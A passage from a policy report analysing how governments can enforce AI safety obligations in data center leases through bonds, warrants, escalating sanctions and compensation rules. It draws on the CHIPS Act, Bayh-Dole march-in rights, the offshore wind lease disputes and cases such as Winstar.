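The government also received a five-year warrant, a right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business. At a share price of $40, using it would cost the other shareholders about $4.8 billion. If a serious safety breach triggered a similar warrant, the penalty would grow with the developer's value, an advantage over a fixed sum. The warrant would still need a clear legal basis. Intel warned investors that courts, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of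 its deal unauthorized or void.

A neutral escrow agent holds 158.7 million of the government's shares and releases them as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, whatever the reason, the government still gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and the rest are canceled. If it paid none of the $3.2 billion, it would receive shares worth about $1.6 billion at $20 each. An escrow for a safety obligation should not reward the government for failing to do its part.

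### How often governments enforce clawbacks

These cases cannot show how often governments recover money after a breach. By January 2025, the CHIPS program had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 factory projects. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), which covers the whole program, had not identified any award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced.

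This is weak evidence of leniency, because some projects have completion dates as late as October 2033 and the government may have withheld payments without announcing it. Some projects were delayed. For example, Micron postponed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, but that does not establish that it missed a date in its award.

The government has more visibly used the program's unpaid money as bargaining power. After President Trump said he wanted to renegotiate the awards, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC increased their planned investments, and Micron received another $275 million. Intel gave the government shares. The government obtained these changes while it still had payments to make, which fits the view that withholding money is easier than recovering it. But the changes do not show that the government would use the same power to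 enforce the companies' original duties.

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues that many CHIPS Act conditions were not legally binding and that officials rolled them back during implementation. It proposes automatic, proportional clawbacks for all federal support for data centers, including faster permits. Independent data would have to prove compliance, and repeated breaches would end the support.

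Proportional repayment makes sense for jobs, since a company that creates half the jobs can return half the money. It suits safety less well, because a developer that runs 19 of 20 required tests may have skipped the one that would have found a dangerous flaw. Returning 5 percent of the benefit would then be far too little. If the benefit was a faster permit, the clawback also needs an agreed dollar value, because the developer cannot return the months it saved. The parties should settle that value at signing, when both still have a reason to agree.

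### Sizing a performance bond

A performance bond can replace the leverage that the government loses each time it releases a tranche. In the running example, the government needs $1,333 million of leverage to deter a $400 million breach, so the bond has to cover whatever the unreleased tranches do not.

| Latest release | Benefits still to come | Bond needed | Bond needed if the developer discounts at 10 percent a year |
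|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $2,250m | None | None |
| Year 2 | $1,500m | None | $201m |
| Year 4 | $750m | $583m | $713m |
| Year 6 | $0 | $1,333m | $1,333m |

The developer should agree to the full schedule of bond increases at signing and post each increase before it receives the next tranche. If the government released the tranche first, it would have less left to withhold if the developer refused to post the increase.

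Officials may be more willing to claim a bond than to close a campus, because claiming a bond lets the site keep running. If they would act on 90 percent of detected breaches instead of 50 percent, a bond of about $324 million after year 4 and $741 million after year 6 could be enough, ignoring discounting. The government should plan for the larger bonds needed at 50 percent unless it has good reason to expect the higher rate.

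The issuer would normally be a bank or an insurer. A bank can provide a standby letter of credit, under which it pays when the government presents specified documents. An insurer's bond may require more proof of the breach. Either would normally require the developer to reimburse it, so the developer still bears the loss unless it is insolvent. Several issuers would probably share the risk of a bond of more than $1 billion.

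A bond's price depends on the developer's credit and on how clearly the contract defines a breach. For example, an annual fee of 1 to 3 percent would come to about $6 million to $17 million a year for the $583 million bond, and $13 million to $40 million for the $1,333 million one. A cash deposit of $1,333 million would cost the developer much more, $80 million a year if it could earn 10 percent on that money elsewhere and the deposit paid 4 percent. The developer will factor these costs into its bid, so the government may pay part of them through lower rent or fewer competing offers.

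A financially weaker developer might have to give the issuer collateral for most of the bond, leaving it less money for construction. The issuer may also refuse to commit for 25 years. A common solution is a letter of credit that renews each year and lets the government draw the full amount if the developer does not replace it before it expires. The government would then hold the money as a deposit until the developer provided a new bond.

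### Courts may see the bond as a penalty

American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance for a breach if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but they may refuse if it is meant to punish. When a loss is hard to prove, the parties have more room in estimating it, which helps with safety obligations. They still need to connect the amount to some harm.

The $1,333 million bond fits this rule badly because its size is based on the developer's gain and the chance of escaping punishment, while a court would consider the government's loss. A skipped test might cause no measurable harm, or it might let a dangerous model reach millions of users, so nobody can reliably estimate that loss when drafting a lease.

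Part of the loss is easier to estimate. If a developer skips a test, the government may have to pay for an independent one, investigate what else went wrong and monitor the site more closely. A schedule that sets a separate amount for each type of breach, with the calculations attached, should be easier to defend than the same large sum for every breach. But these amounts may be far too small to deter a developer that gains $400 million from a breach.

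The legislature can authorize a larger penalty, as Congress did with WAPA's surcharges on power customers. A penalty set by statute does not depend on the contract rule in the same way, although constitutional limits on excessive fines could still apply. Without such a law, the government has a stronger legal position when it refuses a tranche whose conditions the developer has not met than when it demands a huge payment after a breach.

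A court could also order the developer to meet its obligations. In the original subsidy agreement, Intel and the Commerce Department agreed that money would not adequately compensate for breaches of certain duties, including reporting and inspection. The department could ask a court to enforce those duties without proving a financial loss. A safety agreement could treat the duty to give outside testers access in the same way, though a judge would still decide whether to grant the order.

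### When paying is cheaper than complying

A developer may choose to forfeit the bond. At SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of revenue from selling access to AI models, one gigawatt brings in $1,333 million in about five days. At its lower estimate, for companies that rent out computing, this takes six to seven weeks. These are revenues rather than profits, but they show how differently the same bond could affect two developers.

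A bond can also become too small during a race, when a developer gains more by skipping a test. The contract could tie the bond to the developer's revenue, but the developer would have to agree before knowing how large the bond might become.

Intel's original agreement generally let the company resolve a serious default by returning the money, provided it had not caused the default in order to use this option and the department had neither waived the default nor started the dispute process. If the default concerned one project, repayment also ended most of Intel's duties for that project. This is reasonable for a factory subsidy, because a government that gets its money back can pay someone else to build the factory. A similar term in an AI lease would let a developer pay for the right to run an untested model.

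The lease should therefore state that payment does not release the developer from its duty to comply. The developer would have to correct the breach and replace the bond within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and could not run the model again until it had done both. Otherwise, after one forfeiture, there would be no bond left to deter the next breach. Financial penalties still work best alongside a power to stop the activity.

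### Security that survives a change of owner

Governments already require companies to provide financial security for duties that may outlast them. Oil and gas operators in the United States must generally provide it before they get a drilling permit. If an operator stops production and does not clean up, the regulator can use the money to remove the equipment and restore the land. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* recommends similar requirements for data centers, and reports that Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, already requires owners to decommission a data center within 12 months of the end of its useful life and to post bonds for the work.

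Under the Columbia proposal, a new owner would have to follow the same cleanup plan and provide the same kind of security. A safety obligation needs the same rule, because the original bond may cover only the company that posted it. The government should keep the seller's bond in force until the buyer has signed the safety obligation and posted a replacement. Otherwise the site could be without a bond just as new managers take control.

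Intel's original agreement instead would have kept Intel liable if it lost control of its manufacturing business, even for duties that arose afterward, when it could no longer direct the business. This discourages a careless sale, but the original owner may fail before the obligation ends. Requiring a replacement bond from the buyer while keeping the seller liable would cover more of the risk, but it would also make the campus harder to sell.

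A bond can secure cleanup more easily than safe AI development. An engineer can estimate the cost of removing servers and cables, and a contractor can do the work if the owner disappears. Nobody can retrieve model weights that have been stolen and copied, but others could do part of the developer's work. If a developer went bankrupt, the government could use the bond to pay for guarding the campus, erasing the weights from its computers and hiring outside testers to examine any model that a buyer wanted to keep running. Because officials can get price estimates for these tasks, that part of the bond would be easier to defend in court.

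## Making sanctions usable and limiting their misuse

A bond or a right to end a lease deters a breach only if the developer expects officials to use it. Officials often have good reasons to hold back, especially when the sanction is large. Investors worry that officials will use the same powers for purposes unrelated to safety. Smaller sanctions with precise triggers can help with both problems, though some protections for investors also make officials slower to act.

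### Why the largest threat may deter least

Take a campus larger than those in the earlier examples, where losing the lease would strand $10,000 million of the developer's investment. Ending the lease is the agency's only sanction. As before, the developer gains $400 million from a breach and there is a 60 percent chance of detection. But closing the campus would cut off customers, put people out of work and anger lenders, so the developer sees only a 1 percent chance that officials would do it. Its expected loss is:

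**0.6 × 0.01 × $10,000m = $60m**

The developer comes out $340 million ahead on average by breaking its promise. It gains $400 million from the breach and would lose $6 billion if the sanction were used, so the threat deters the breach only if the chance of use is at least 6.7 percent ($400 million divided by $6 billion). More inspections would not solve the problem, because even if the agency detected every breach, the expected loss would be just $100 million.

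The table shows how costly a sanction has to be at different values of q.

| Chance that officials act (q) | Loss to the developer needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|
| 1% | $66,667m |
| 10% | $6,667m |
| 50% | $1,333m |
| 90% | $741m |

In the example of the option on adjoining land, raising q from 50 to 90 percent cuts the leverage needed by 44 percent. A government with little left to withhold may therefore do better by making its sanctions easier to use than by looking for larger ones.

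Nobody can measure q, the probability that a breach will lead to the sanction, before the first breach occurs. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of q. A cautious company might take even a 1 percent chance of losing its main campus seriously, but its estimate will change once it sees how officials handle a real case. If they overlook the first skipped test, every developer with a similar agreement has reason to lower its estimate.

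### Powers that governments keep but rarely use

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. The funding agency has "march-in rights", which let it require the patent owner to license the invention to someone else, or grant the license itself if the owner refuses. It can do this on four grounds, including failure to develop the invention and an unmet health or safety need.

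No agency has used this power, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. Agencies had received about a dozen requests and declined them all. Most requests sought lower prices for drugs or other medical technology. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. In 2023 the health department refused one of the Xtandi requests, partly because the process was lengthy and the patents had only a few years left, with expiry dates between May 2026 and August 2027.

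A safety sanction could fail for the same reason, since a developer may replace a model before a long proceeding about it ends. March-in is also hard to start. The agency must show that its own money led to the invention, and some patents do not disclose federal support. No court has interpreted the grounds for marching in. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. Two years later it had no date for finishing the guidance, because the agencies could not agree.

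Several people GAO interviewed still considered the power valuable because it gives patent owners a reason to bring inventions to market. As with cable renewals, rare use could mean that the threat works. But agencies refused every request they received, so patent owners had little reason to expect that one would be granted.

Universities do end licenses. One official told GAO that the university's agreements set deadlines for developing and selling an invention, and that the university terminates the license if the company fails to meet them. It can then license the invention to another company. The university gives up little by ending an unused license, and a missed deadline is easy to prove.

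The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations for up to eight years, also seldom uses its power to take them off the air. Since 1996 the law has required it to renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The commission can consider rival applicants only after it has refused renewal. It also has milder sanctions, since it can attach conditions to a renewal or shorten the license period.

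The FCC's best-known refusal to renew a license shows how difficult this sanction is to use. In 1980 the FCC voted not to renew RKO General's television licenses in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, after misconduct by its parent company and a lack of candor by RKO itself. An appeals court upheld only the Boston decision. RKO gave up that station in 1982, about 13 years after rivals first challenged the license. That year Congress also changed the law so that RKO could keep its New York license by moving the station to New Jersey. An AI developer with a large campus would also have years to seek help from courts and politicians.

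### How dependence lowers the chance of action

Officials become less willing to close a site when they need what it produces, such as the computing power the Army will take as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway. If this dependence lowered q from 50 percent to 10 percent, the loss needed to deter the breach would rise fivefold, to $6,667 million, even with the lease unchanged.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar process across society. As the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, the immediate harms of restricting it become larger and more visible. Investors also commit money on the assumption that AI will keep improving. He rates this dependence as difficult to reverse.

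Companies may encourage it. Barnett expects AI developers to gain wealth and political power, lobby against restrictions and perhaps use their own models to influence public opinion. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. He considers company influence reversible, though, and notes that job losses or misuse of AI could shift public opinion in the opposite direction.

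He considers whether governments could restrain AI development worldwide, and his ratings are judgments rather than measurements. A dispute over one lease is smaller than that, and customers may be able to move to another data center. But a developer with many government customers could affect the chance of action at every one of its sites.

The government could limit its dependence by keeping a second supplier for any essential service and testing every year whether it can switch. It could also give the enforcement decision to an agency that does not use the site's computing. Barnett suggests reducing the costs of a restraint regime by letting existing AI systems keep running. Similarly, a chip's operating license could block only large training runs. Leaving existing systems running would not be enough if the current model were the dangerous one.

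### A ladder of sanctions

A ladder of sanctions lets officials start with one they are willing to use and increase the pressure if the developer does not respond. The version below uses the time periods in the model lease clause and the lender timetable.

| Step | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, and a stop to the activity concerned | An assessor reports a missed test, a refused inspection or a security gap | The assessor; the stop is automatic |
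| Freeze on expansion | The developer has no valid compliance certificate | Nobody; without a certificate, no more land, power or chips are due |
| Bond forfeiture | A serious breach continues after 30 days, or was deliberate | The agency's enforcement official, using a fixed schedule of amounts |
| Suspension from the site | 10 days after the time to correct the breach ends | The leaseholder, as the lease requires |
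| Termination of the lease | The leaseholder has failed to act and lenders have had six months to replace it | The head of the agency, after a hearing |

Two moderate sanctions can together deter a breach that neither would deter alone. Suppose a breach would gain the developer $400 million and has a 60 percent chance of being detected. A freeze would cost the developer $500 million and forfeiting the bond another $300 million, and each has a 90 percent chance of following detection. The expected loss is $270 million from the freeze and $162 million from the bond, and the total of $432 million exceeds the gain. A 1 percent chance that detection leads to termination on the $10 billion campus would add only $60 million.

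This works only if the developer can't end the sanctions at little cost. A company that skips a test and releases its model might run the test a month later, after it has made its $400 million. In the earlier power example, with 300 megawatts still to come, a one-month freeze would cost the company $125 million. With a 0.6 probability of detection and a 0.9 probability of action after detection, the expected loss is about $68 million. A six-month minimum freeze would cost $750 million, raising the expected loss to about $405 million, slightly more than the company gained.

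A serious breach should therefore bring a minimum freeze or a forfeiture that the developer cannot recover by correcting the problem later. Honest mistakes need different treatment, because a developer that expects the full penalty even if it promptly reports its own security gap has a reason to keep quiet, which makes detection less likely. The schedule can set a lower penalty for developers that report promptly, provided they do not keep profits earned through the breach.

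Once the developer has all the land and power it wants, freezing further grants no longer deters it, so the bond must be large enough to deter a breach on its own. Termination is still useful as a last step because a developer might otherwise accept every smaller penalty and continue the breach. It should rarely be the first response unless continued operation is dangerous.

### Who finds the breach and what happens automatically

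The developer should not choose the person who decides whether it has complied. The agency could appoint an independent assessor, paid from a fund the developer contributes to in advance. Barnett lists several other ways for governments to learn what developers are doing, including outside audits, interviews, whistleblower protections and permanent on-site inspectors like those at US nuclear plants. These inspectors would need the same specialist help with model tests as the Army's lease inspectors.

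The assessor should establish the facts, and a different official should decide on serious penalties. An assessor who knows that one bad report will close a campus may hesitate to write it. Automatic termination would in principle raise q, the chance that a reported breach leads to termination, to 100 percent, but it could lower the chance that anyone reports a breach. If assessors then reported only 3 percent of breaches, the expected loss on the $10 billion campus would be $300 million, too little to deter the breach.

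Automatic consequences are therefore better suited to the lower steps, where a mistake does less harm and officials can correct it. A certificate that expires unless an assessor renews it is especially useful because, as with the lease renewals described earlier, the developer loses out if officials do nothing. To release the next tranche anyway, an official would have to waive the requirement in writing, after public notice.

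An automatic trigger still needs a precise definition. Crowell & Moring's *What University Licensors Should Learn From TexasLDPC v. Broadcom* (2026) describes a patent license from Texas A&M University that would end automatically if the company holding it ceased business operations. The company ran out of money, stopped developing the technology and turned entirely to suing over the patents. A district court decided that the license had ended, but an appeals court disagreed because other terms of the agreement treated lawsuits as part of the business.

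A lease that ends a benefit when a developer "ceases responsible testing" invites the same argument. The wording "no certificate dated within the past 12 months" is much easier to apply, but a developer could hold a valid certificate and still have a serious security problem, so the agreement needs a precise trigger for the automatic freeze and a broader definition of breach for the steps that officials decide on.

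The patent system offers a small example of a clear reporting duty with real consequences. Companies and universities must report federally funded inventions through an online system called iEdison. National Law Review's *iEdison* reports at least one public case in which a contractor that broke these rules transferred its patent to the government. Agencies usually accept a good-faith correction, so this case does not show that enforcement is strict. But the government did obtain the patent because of a reporting failure, while the much broader march-in power remained unused.

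Automatic rules can hurt a developer that has done nothing wrong, for example if a short-staffed agency fails to send an assessor before the developer's certificate expires. The lease should extend the certificate, for perhaps 60 days, if the developer requested the inspection on time and gave the assessor full access. Otherwise an agency could stop an expansion by failing to inspect on time.

### Rarely used powers can still become threats

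A developer's lenders have reason to distrust this ladder of sanctions, because officials can threaten a sanction to get something unrelated, even if they never impose it. In August 2025, during a wider conflict between the Trump administration and Harvard University, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused Harvard of failing its obligations to taxpayers and announced a review of its compliance with the Bayh-Dole Act. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents at stake could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The American Institute of Physics noted that the Commerce Department could take ownership of patents or license them to others.

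Agencies had still never used their march-in rights by the time of GAO's February 2026 report. Even so, Harvard had to consider a threat to use them, which drug companies had safely ignored for decades.

A regulator's threat can influence license holders even if no license is taken away. In broadcasting, for example, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr suggested in September 2025 that television stations could face regulatory action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back within a week. Some station owners had also objected to the remarks, so Carr's threat may not have been the only reason for the suspension.

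A broad, rarely used power may therefore do little to enforce the original obligation, yet remain available to an official with a different aim. Investors may react before the power is used. Universities submitted 52 comments on the draft march-in guidance, all opposed, and many warned that companies would be less willing to license and develop federally funded inventions.

### What happened to offshore wind leases

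Offshore wind developers have experienced this risk more directly. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop reviewing wind projects. A federal court struck down the freeze in December because the accompanying review had gone on for ten months with no end in sight, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Ends Appeal to Keep Moratorium on Wind Energy Leases*. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026.

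In December 2025, the Interior Department also ordered work to stop on five projects off the East Coast. One was Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion wind farm almost 87 percent complete. Its lawyer told the court that the stoppage cost about $1.44 million a day. Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026) reports that the remaining work would take at least 41 days and that a specialized ship had to leave on February 22. Judge Royce Lamberth let construction resume on January 12, 41 days before that date.

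This was close to the hold-up that Vernon's theory predicts, because the developer had already spent most of its money and each day of delay was expensive. The government argued that new classified national security information justified the order. Lamberth accepted that officials can suspend work for security reasons, but only in "emergency situations" and with specific evidence of harm that they cannot otherwise avoid. He was not persuaded that there was an emergency. Officials had learned of the information in November but waited until December 22 to act.

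After judges blocked the stop-work orders, the department started paying developers to give up other leases. Latitude Media counted about $2.7 billion for nine lease areas in the four months from March 2026:

| Company or project | Leases given up | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | 2 | $928m |
| Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind | 2 | $885m |
| Invenergy | 4 | $765m |
| Duke Energy | 1 | $129m |

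By late September the total had passed $4 billion for a dozen leases, according to PhillyVoice's *N.J. joins lawsuit challenging Trump's payouts to stop offshore wind projects* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum defended the Invenergy deal by claiming that the leases had rested on false assumptions that subsidies would continue indefinitely and that there were no security concerns. Critics questioned whether the department could legally pay. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for court judgments and settlements of real legal claims against the government.

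Seven states led by New York sued in June over the TotalEnergies deal. The Maritime Executive's *Nine States Sue Trump Administration to Stop Offshore Wind Buybacks* reports that eight eastern states and California filed three more lawsuits on September 22. California calls the agreement it is challenging a "sham settlement" and cites a legal limit on what the government can pay when it cancels an offshore lease. The courts had not ruled on these claims by October 30, according to *Offshore Wind Buyback Faces State Lawsuits* (Jones, 2026).

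The buyouts are a weaker example of hold-up than the stop-work orders because the companies agreed to them and received money, and several of the projects were at an early stage. Invenergy had told New Jersey in November 2025 that it was not proceeding with the largest of its projects, months before the government paid for the lease. But some developers may have accepted because they no longer expected approval. Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump Administration Concedes Defeat on Wind Farm Freeze* (2026) reports that Golden State Wind's settlement referred to classified security concerns that would have prevented the project from operating.

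Winning in court has not ended the uncertainty either. Associated Press' *Trump again targets offshore wind, risking deal to speed approvals* reports that the Interior Department is seeking to reconsider its approval of Revolution Wind, which has finished construction. A data center owner would see the same danger if the government could keep reopening the data center's permission to operate.

### The missing compensation formula and the Winstar case

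Latitude Media pointed out that data centers on Energy Department land lack the compensation formula that the offshore leasing law gives wind farms. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, warned that a future administration could treat a data center the way the current one has treated wind farms.

Even without a compensation formula, the government may owe the developer money for taking back a site, depending on the terms of the lease and on ordinary contract law. If the lease lets the government leave at any time without paying, the developer may get nothing. If it does not, ending the lease early would normally be a breach. A formula can also work against a company by limiting what it receives, as California's argument about offshore leases shows.

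The leading case on such breaches is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthier savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count an accounting asset toward their required capital. Congress took away most of this benefit in 1989, after the takeovers. Regulators then seized two of the three institutions in the case for having too little capital.

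The Supreme Court decided that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that regulators had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, not to keep it unchanged. Congress could therefore change the rules, but the government had to pay the companies that had relied on its promise. The oil companies in *Mobil Oil* later recovered their money under similar principles.

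This protection is valuable to a developer but slow. Courts usually order the federal government to pay damages for breaking a contract instead of ordering it to keep performing. Glendale Federal, the institution in *Winstar* that regulators did not seize, received a final award of about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after the law changed. Lenders to a closed data center might not be able to wait that long.

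*Winstar* leaves the government room to enforce safety conditions. The government does not breach a lease by ending it for a violation the lease lists, provided officials follow the agreed procedure and can prove what happened. Nor does it usually break a contract by passing a general law. Courts are reluctant to find that it has promised away its power to legislate unless the promise is unmistakable. A law requiring every large data center to protect model weights would therefore carry less legal risk than one aimed at a single leaseholder. Officials should still avoid promising a developer that its testing duties will never change, because the government might have to pay damages if Congress later changed them.

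### Conditions the Constitution may not allow

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it was free to refuse the benefit altogether. Courts apply the doctrine more or less strictly depending on the right and the benefit.

The rules are clearest for permits to build on private land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a family replace a beach house only if the family gave the public a path across its property. The Supreme Court found that the path was not adequately connected to the officials' main concern, which was that the house would block the view of the sea. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that such a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both requirements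 to demands for money and to permits that officials refuse because the owner will not agree to their demands.

These cases are less directly relevant to a lease of public land, because the government is offering its own property. They matter more if a city requires a large payment or a transfer of land in exchange for a building permit for a private data center. A bond that secures cleanup at the site is clearly connected to the project, but a demand to fund an unrelated city program would be hard to defend.

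The First Amendment also limits the conditions the government can impose. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its own program pays for, but it may not use the money to control speech outside the program. By that reasoning, a duty to protect model weights stored on leased land should be relatively safe from challenge. A duty covering every model the developer makes anywhere would prevent evasion more effectively but be easier to challenge. A condition on the political views a model expresses would be even harder to defend. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers or a company's decision to release a model.

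Outside testing may also require a developer to reveal trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a pesticide maker that submitted data to register a product generally had no claim to compensation if it knew in advance how the government could use the data. It could have a claim if the government broke a promise to keep the data confidential. An AI agreement should therefore state who will see the developer's information and what they may do with it.

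### Protecting the developer without making sanctions unusable

Investors usually ask for narrow grounds for sanctions, a right of appeal, and compensation if the government ends the deal without a breach. Each request is reasonable but can make enforcement harder.

Narrow grounds keep an official from ending a lease over a political dispute or to get a factory built in another state. The list of grounds has to cover important duties, including some added by later revisions, but should exclude a general "public interest" ground. National security needs special care because the evidence may be secret. The lease could allow an immediate, temporary stop for a security threat and require an expert with clearance to review the evidence within 30 days, as the model clause does for emergency revisions.

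An appeal needs to be quick enough to help. US Wind, which plans a wind farm off Maryland, asked a court to stop the government from revoking its permit. According to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Remand Second Offshore Wind Approval*, the judge ruled that the company had to wait until the Interior Department acted. The ruling may be legally sound, but a threat can frighten lenders long before officials act on it. An independent panel that had to decide within 30 days would protect a data center owner sooner.

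Some sanctions should stay in force while the panel hears an appeal, or a developer could appeal simply to gain time. The freeze on expansion should stay, since the existing campus can keep operating. Termination should wait for the panel's decision unless running the site is dangerous, because a closed campus would be difficult to reopen. If the panel overturns a one-month freeze on the 300 megawatts in the earlier example, compensating the developer for lost profit would cost up to $125 million. Wrongly closing the larger campus could cost $10 billion.

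This difference also affects officials' willingness to act. If they see a 20 percent chance of losing the appeal, the expected cost of compensation is $25 million for the freeze and $2 billion for termination. Strong compensation rights therefore make an already unlikely termination even less likely, but they discourage officials much less from using the lower steps of the ladder.

*Economics of International Investment Agreements* (Horn and Tangerås, 2021) offers a way to decide when the government should pay. In its model, a company builds a plant abroad before anyone knows how much harm it will cause, and the host country later decides whether to stop production. A host that never had to pay would ignore the company's loss and close too many plants, but if it always had to pay, companies would ignore the harm and build too much. Under the model's agreement, the host pays full compensation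 for stopping production if the harm is below an agreed threshold and nothing if it is above. Under some conditions, this rule leads to the best decisions for both countries together.

A data center lease could use the same division. The developer would receive compensation if the government wanted the land for another purpose or ended the lease over a trivial fault, but not if it ended the lease over a serious, uncorrected safety breach. In the model, everyone can tell how severe the harm is, but with AI the government and the developer may disagree, so they need an agreed assessor and a list of serious breaches. A good agreement in the model also sometimes requires the government to regulate and pay, which suggests that compensation payments are not always a sign of abuse.

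Compensation may protect investors better than it restrains officials. The Judgment Fund would usually pay a court award against the federal government, so an agency that wrongly ended a lease might lose nothing from its own budget. Congress could require the agency to repay the fund and explain the payment publicly. That would discourage misuse but also give cautious officials another reason not to end leases.

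Compensation for ending a data center lease without a breach should be no more than the developer's unrecovered investment or the value of its remaining interest in the site, whichever is lower. If the lease always repaid everything the developer had spent, a company with a failing campus might welcome termination. Invenergy received money for a wind project it had already decided not to pursue. An independent valuer could value the developer's interest as it stood before the government announced its plans, so that officials could not reduce the compensation by first threatening to close the campus.
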